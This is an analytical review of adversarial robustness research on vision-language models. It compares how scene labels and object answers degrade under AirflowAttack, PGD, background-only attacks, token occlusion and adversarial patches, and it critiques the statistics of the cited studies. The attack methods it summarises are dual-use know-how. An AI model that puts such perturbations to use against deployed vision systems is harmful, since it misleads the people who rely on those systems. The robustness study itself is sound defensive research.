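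| Model | Scene accuracy, clean | Attacked | Relative fall | Object F1, clean | Attacked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.24 | 21.83 | 38% | 33.19 | 28.60 | 14% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.66 | 14.63 | 38% | 24.18 | 23.64 | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.46 | 16.22 | 24% | 26.72 | 24.47 | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.54 | 16.22 | 31% | 25.35 | 25.28 | 0.3% |
| GeoChat | 24.27 | 19.39 | 20% | 25.91 | 21.73 | 16% |
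| H2RSVLM | 24.27 | 20.37 | 16% | 25.52 | 22.53 | 12% |

Scene accuracy fell by a larger share than object F1 on every model. The difference was large on the general-purpose models but only about four percentage points on the two remote-sensing models.

Su and colleagues ran 18 comparisons, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/18, or 0.0028. They report that four of the six scene results meet this threshold and none of the object results do. However, the printed scene percentages fit 820 images, not the stated 1,000. With 820 images, the LLaVA-1.5 result has a p-value of about 0.007 on the same test and no longer meets the threshold, but the other three results still do.

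The test is also poorly suited to F1, because it treats each answer as either right or wrong. F1 gives partial credit, so it varies less between images than the test assumes, and a real fall in F1 could fail to reach significance. The paper's appendix calls the F1 comparisons descriptive, which partly acknowledges this problem.

### Why the two scores are hard to compare

Partial credit also makes object answers look more stable than scene answers. In one published example, an attack changed the answer from "buildings, roads, cars, trees" to "tennis courts, buildings, roads, trees". The new answer omitted cars and added tennis courts, but if the clean list was entirely correct, F1 fell only from 1 to 0.75. A wrong scene label lowers the score from 1 to 0.

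A model can also get some F1 while using little of the image. Buildings, roads and trees appear in many aerial images, so a stock answer that names them will often be partly right. If such an answer scores around 20, a fall from 25.52 to 22.53 removes about half of the F1 that the model got from the image. Su and colleagues could have measured this floor by asking the same question about a blank picture. Scene accuracy was at most 35% before the attack, so the attack could lower it only through the minority of images that the model had classified correctly.

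The two questions also do not cleanly separate compact evidence from evidence spread over a scene. The object lists include land cover, which can fill a picture, and the most common scene labels in this image set include "airplane", "bridge" and "tennis", which name compact things.

If patterns damage scenes because they are spread out, a more local disturbance should damage scenes less and objects more. The other infrared disturbances provide a check on this. The hot and cold blocks consist of seven smooth blobs near the center of the image. The table shows the relative falls, averaged over the six models.

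| Pattern | Fall in scene accuracy | Fall in object F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirflowAttack | 28% | 9% | 3.2 |
| Turbulence | 29% | 11% | 2.5 |
| Stripe noise | 22% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Sensor drift | 21% | 7% | 2.9 |
| Hot and cold blocks | 19% | 7% | 2.6 |

Scene accuracy fell about two and a half to three times as much as object F1 under every pattern, including the blobs. On Qwen2.5-VL, scene accuracy was 21.83% under both the blobs and AirflowAttack. The larger drop in scene accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from the questions and how they are scored. AirflowAttack has the highest ratio of the five, so a small effect of the kind Su and colleagues propose is still possible.

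A second evaluation in the same paper suggests the opposite. GPT-4o mini, a language model that accepts images, graded Qwen2.5-VL's answers before and after each attack. Su and colleagues divided the loss in grade by the average pixel change and called the result efficiency. AirflowAttack scored 1,734 on objects and 1,103 on scenes. It uses the same pattern for both questions, so the loss in grade was roughly 57% larger for object answers than for scene answers. Object answers also lost more under turbulence, stripe noise and the blobs, but slightly less under sensor drift.

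These grades are also biased. Su and colleagues counted every fall in grade but treated every rise as zero, so harmless variation between two answers adds to the measured damage. A list of objects can vary in more ways than a short scene label, so the grades don't prove that objects are more fragile. They do show that the ranking depends on the scoring method.

### More infrared cues under attack

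A third question was about which infrared features the image contained. Under attack, accuracy rose from 86.59% to 94.43% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 81.13% to 82.94% for InstructBLIP, but fell by between 1.4 and 3.6 percentage points for the other four models. Su and colleagues suggest that the airflow texture looks like real thermal evidence, such as temperature gradients, and makes some models more confident in a wrong analysis.

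The experiment didn't measure probabilities, so it doesn't show that softmax confidence rose. The effect doesn't require airflow, because the other four disturbances also raised Qwen2.5-VL's score, to between 93.90% and 94.07%. The question lists features that the model should mention if it detects them, including high contrast, bright structures and dark regions. Almost any added pattern might lead a model to mention more of these features, and the scoring would count those mentions as correct. This fits the idea that an attack can add evidence as well as hide it.

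### Parts of the image and kinds of scene

Su and colleagues also restricted the pattern to one part of the image and counted label flips on the ViT-B/32 surrogate, using 416 images.

| Area that the pattern covers | Labels flipped |
|---|---|
| Full image | 47.6% |
| Right | 42.6% |
| Center | 42.3% |
| Bottom | 38.9% |
| Left | 36.3% |
| Top | 34.6% |

The full pattern flips 13 percentage points more labels than the top part alone, so coverage matters. But the top part has almost three quarters of the full effect, which is a large share if scene evidence is spread evenly over the image. The paper's formula may explain some of this, because it rescales the mask that controls the pattern's strength so that its peak is always 1. This can make a partial pattern stronger than the full pattern in the same area. The test also covers only scene labels, so it provides no comparison between scenes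 and objects.

Flip rates for individual scene classes fit the hypothesis more closely. On the same backbone, all 9 desert images, all 6 cloud images and 10 of 11 beach images changed label, but only 1 of 8 storage tank images and 3 of 8 tennis court images did. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence interval for storage tanks, about 2% to 47%, is still below the lower end of the interval for deserts, about 70%.

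Other classes fit this pattern less well. Dense residential areas had the lowest flip rate, at 2 of 19 images, although their evidence is a pattern of roofs repeated across the picture. Only 6 of 19 forest images flipped, even though a forest is mostly texture. Stadiums are large, distinctive structures, yet 16 of 20 stadium images flipped. High contrast and regular geometry seem to describe the stable classes better than compactness does. Su and colleagues also chose these classes from the top and bottom of the ranking, so comparing them overstates the typical difference between classes.

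### Scene and object datasets under white-box attack

Scenes and objects can be compared on the same score using standard datasets. SUN397 contains 397 kinds of scene, and Caltech-101 contains 101 kinds of object. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) reports results for CLIP ViT-B/32 under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255. The table also gives the share of clean accuracy that survived, for the original model and for versions fine-tuned with the adversarial training methods FARE and TeCoA.

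| Dataset | Classes | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Share kept, original | Share kept, FARE | Share kept, TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, objects | 101 | 85.7% | 14.7% | 17% | 63% | 77% |
| Oxford Pets, breeds | 37 | 87.4% | 1.0% | 1% | 39% | 62% |
| Flowers | 102 | 65.5% | 1.1% | 2% | 36% | 60% |
| SUN397, scenes | 397 | 58.5% | 1.1% | 2% | 28% | 53% |
| Food-101, dishes | 101 | 83.9% | 0.7% | 1% | 21% | 46% |
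| Stanford Cars, models | 196 | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 18% | 42% |
| FGVC Aircraft, variants | 100 | 20.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 13% | 47% |

On the original model, Caltech-101 kept nine times as large a share of its accuracy as the scene dataset SUN397, which would support the hypothesis on its own, but the datasets of pets, food and cars, which are also objects, did no better than SUN397. On the two fine-tuned models, which keep enough accuracy to rank the datasets, SUN397 comes fourth of seven both times, even though it has by far the most classes and each extra class gives the attacker another possible target.

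How similar the classes are probably explains more than whether they are scenes or objects. The classes in Caltech-101 are very different from one another, while those in Oxford Pets are all breeds of cat or dog. Similar classes have similar captions, which keeps the gaps between their scores small. High clean accuracy doesn't make up for these small gaps, since accuracy on Oxford Pets fell from 87.4% to 1.0% under attack.

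Caltech-101's advantage also depends on the backbone. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) used the same budget and number of steps on CLIP ViT-B/16. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to less than 2% on Caltech-101 and from 63.6% to less than 1% on SUN397.

ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are mostly objects, is a better match for SUN397 because CLIP has nearly the same clean accuracy on both. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both datasets on ViT-B/32, along with Caltech-256, a larger dataset related to Caltech-101. One of their attacks moves the embedding of the whole image away from its clean position, another does the same to the vectors of the individual patches, and a third raises the cross-entropy. The table gives percent accuracy.

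| Attack | Budget | Caltech-256 | ImageNet | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.0 | 59.1 | 57.7 |
| Moves the image embedding | 4/255 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Moves the image embedding | 8/255 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Moves the patch vectors | 4/255 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Moves the patch vectors | 8/255 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Raises the cross-entropy | 4/255 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

ImageNet and SUN397 start within two points of each other and stay within two points under every attack. ImageNet has two and a half times as many classes, which should put it at a disadvantage, so object evidence may still be slightly more robust when the number of classes is equal. That difference would be far smaller than the gap between Caltech and SUN397 suggests. Any comparison between datasets is uncertain because they can differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to scenes. *The Effects of Image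 Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that models of handwritten digits were inherently more robust than models of the small photos in CIFAR-10.

Models also fail on questions about objects when the attack targets the right encoder. Mei and colleagues perturbed the patch vectors of the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 4/255, then asked whether particular objects were present. F1 fell from 84.5 to 42.8, below the 66.7 that a model would score by always answering yes if half the correct answers were yes. Under AirflowAttack, the object F1 of LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 26.72 to 24.47. The two tests used different questions and images, but LLaVA-1.5 clearly has no general protection for object evidence.

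The same kind of attack can also make a model worse at locating objects. ReCLIP uses CLIP to locate the object that a phrase describes. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the attack lowered its accuracy on one set of photos from 48.2% to 27.1%.

### Attacks that leave the object untouched

If a compact object were enough to keep the predicted class unchanged, an attack on the background alone should fail. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this on Inception v3, an older ImageNet classifier, in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*. They drew a box around the main object in each of nine images and ran PGD only on the pixels outside it.

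The average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and that class wasn't among the network's top ten predictions for any attacked image. The attack changed about half of the pixels on average. In a picture of a hammer, it changed only 15.5% of them, but the probability of "hammer" fell from 0.926 to 0.0004 and the label became "hand blower".

Nine images can illustrate the effect but are too few to measure it. The boxes were imperfect, so the attack changed a few of the objects' own pixels. The classifier had already misclassified one image, a kite, before the attack. Without that image, the average still fell from 0.80 to 0.0002, so the kite doesn't explain the result. The attack was also white-box and fitted to each image, unlike AirflowAttack.

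The hammer remained as visible as before, so the attack must have worked by changing how the network processed everything around it. In the rough model of 49 patches, this corresponds to adding evidence for a rival class. For the same reason, a person's ability to recognize the object under attack is a poor guide to whether the classifier will.

Rothberg and colleagues then attacked a small network for CIFAR-10, again without changing the middle of each image. Accuracy fell from 95.17% to 59.26%. The cross-entropy loss rose from 0.21 on clean images to 2.96 under this attack, and to 54.00 when the attack could change every pixel. The background was therefore a weakness, but the attack was much stronger when it could also change the middle of the image, where the object usually is.

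Training can make a network robust to attacks on the background while leaving its evidence from the object easy to corrupt. After Rothberg and colleagues trained the network on images with attacked backgrounds, its loss under a background attack was 0.23, close to its loss of 0.21 on clean images. Under an attack on the whole image, its loss was still 45.37.

### Covering the object

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) measured how much chat models depend on the part of an image that contains an object. The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 vectors, called tokens, one for each patch. The researchers replaced some of these with an average token that carries no information about the image, then asked the model to list the objects it saw. The table shows how often the version of LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter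 language model named the object.

| Tokens replaced | Share of the image | Object named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% |
| The object's interior, without its rim | 3% | 55.3% |
| The whole object | 8% | 19.4% |
| The object and a one-token ring around it | 14% | 11.3% |
| Random tokens | 8% | 56.6% |
| Random tokens | 48% | 54.8% |

Replacing the object's tokens caused a drop of 39 percentage points, while replacing the same number of random tokens caused a drop of 1.5. InternVL-3.5, a newer model, showed the same dependence, falling from 83.3% to 33.2%. Evidence concentrated in one object is therefore easy to remove if an attacker knows where the object is.

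The evidence in one object is also partly redundant. Randomly removing 48% of the tokens would take out about half of a typical object, yet the model named the object almost as often as before. The object's rim alone was also nearly enough for the model to name it. Each token leaves the encoder with some information from its neighbors, which may help the remaining tokens make up for the missing ones. An occlusion has to cover nearly the whole object to be effective.

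The arrangement of image tokens, by contrast, hardly mattered for naming objects. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the tokens, LLaVA-1.5 named the object 62.4% of the time, slightly more often than without shuffling, but it almost lost the ability to locate the object. Copying an object's tokens into the area around it made the predicted box grow. The evidence for an object's name therefore seems to be in the object's own tokens, largely regardless of their arrangement.

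The choice of images exaggerates this dependence. Schaumlöffel and colleagues digitally removed each object and kept only cases where the models then stopped reporting it. Applying this filter with all three models left 2,248 of 6,403 labeled objects. They designed the filter to exclude objects that a model could guess from their surroundings, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor. The study also did not test scene labels or attacks that optimize the replaced area.

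An adversarial patch is a small region that the attacker optimizes and can change almost without limit, often because it represents a printed sticker. It can create strong evidence for another class as well as cover evidence for the correct one. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) reports that both patches and universal perturbations fool networks that classify aerial scenes. Because a scene's evidence is spread out, a patch can hide only some of it, but the spread doesn't limit how much evidence the patch can add for another class.

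Physical patches, unlike digital patterns, have to work as the camera moves. *AdvScene* (2026) computes a patch from one view of a real scene, fixes it in place in a digital reconstruction of that scene, and varies nine aspects of the view, including angle, distance and zoom. Some affected the attack much more than others. A patch that succeeds in one photograph may therefore fail in the next, whatever kind of evidence the classifier uses.

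### Which evidence is sturdier depends on the attack

Compact, high-contrast evidence seems to hold up somewhat better than evidence spread over a scene against a faint fixed pattern computed on another model. AirflowAttack's results by class support this, as does a gap in scores, though the gap shrinks after accounting for the scoring method. Neither kind of evidence gives useful protection against an attack that can follow the target model's gradients over the whole image. An attack that leaves the object untouched can still lower confidence if the classifier also uses the background.

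Evidence spread over a scene should withstand occlusion better than evidence in one object, because no small area holds all of it. This is an inference from the results on objects, and it would fail for a scene that the model recognizes by a single object, such as an airport with one airplane.

A direct test would classify the same photos by scene and by object. Both tasks should have the same number of classes and similar margins on the clean images. The attack could then perturb the object, the background or a random area of equal size, with the same budget each time. Recording the logits would show whether the correct class lost support or a rival gained it, which determines whether a recognizable object can keep its label.
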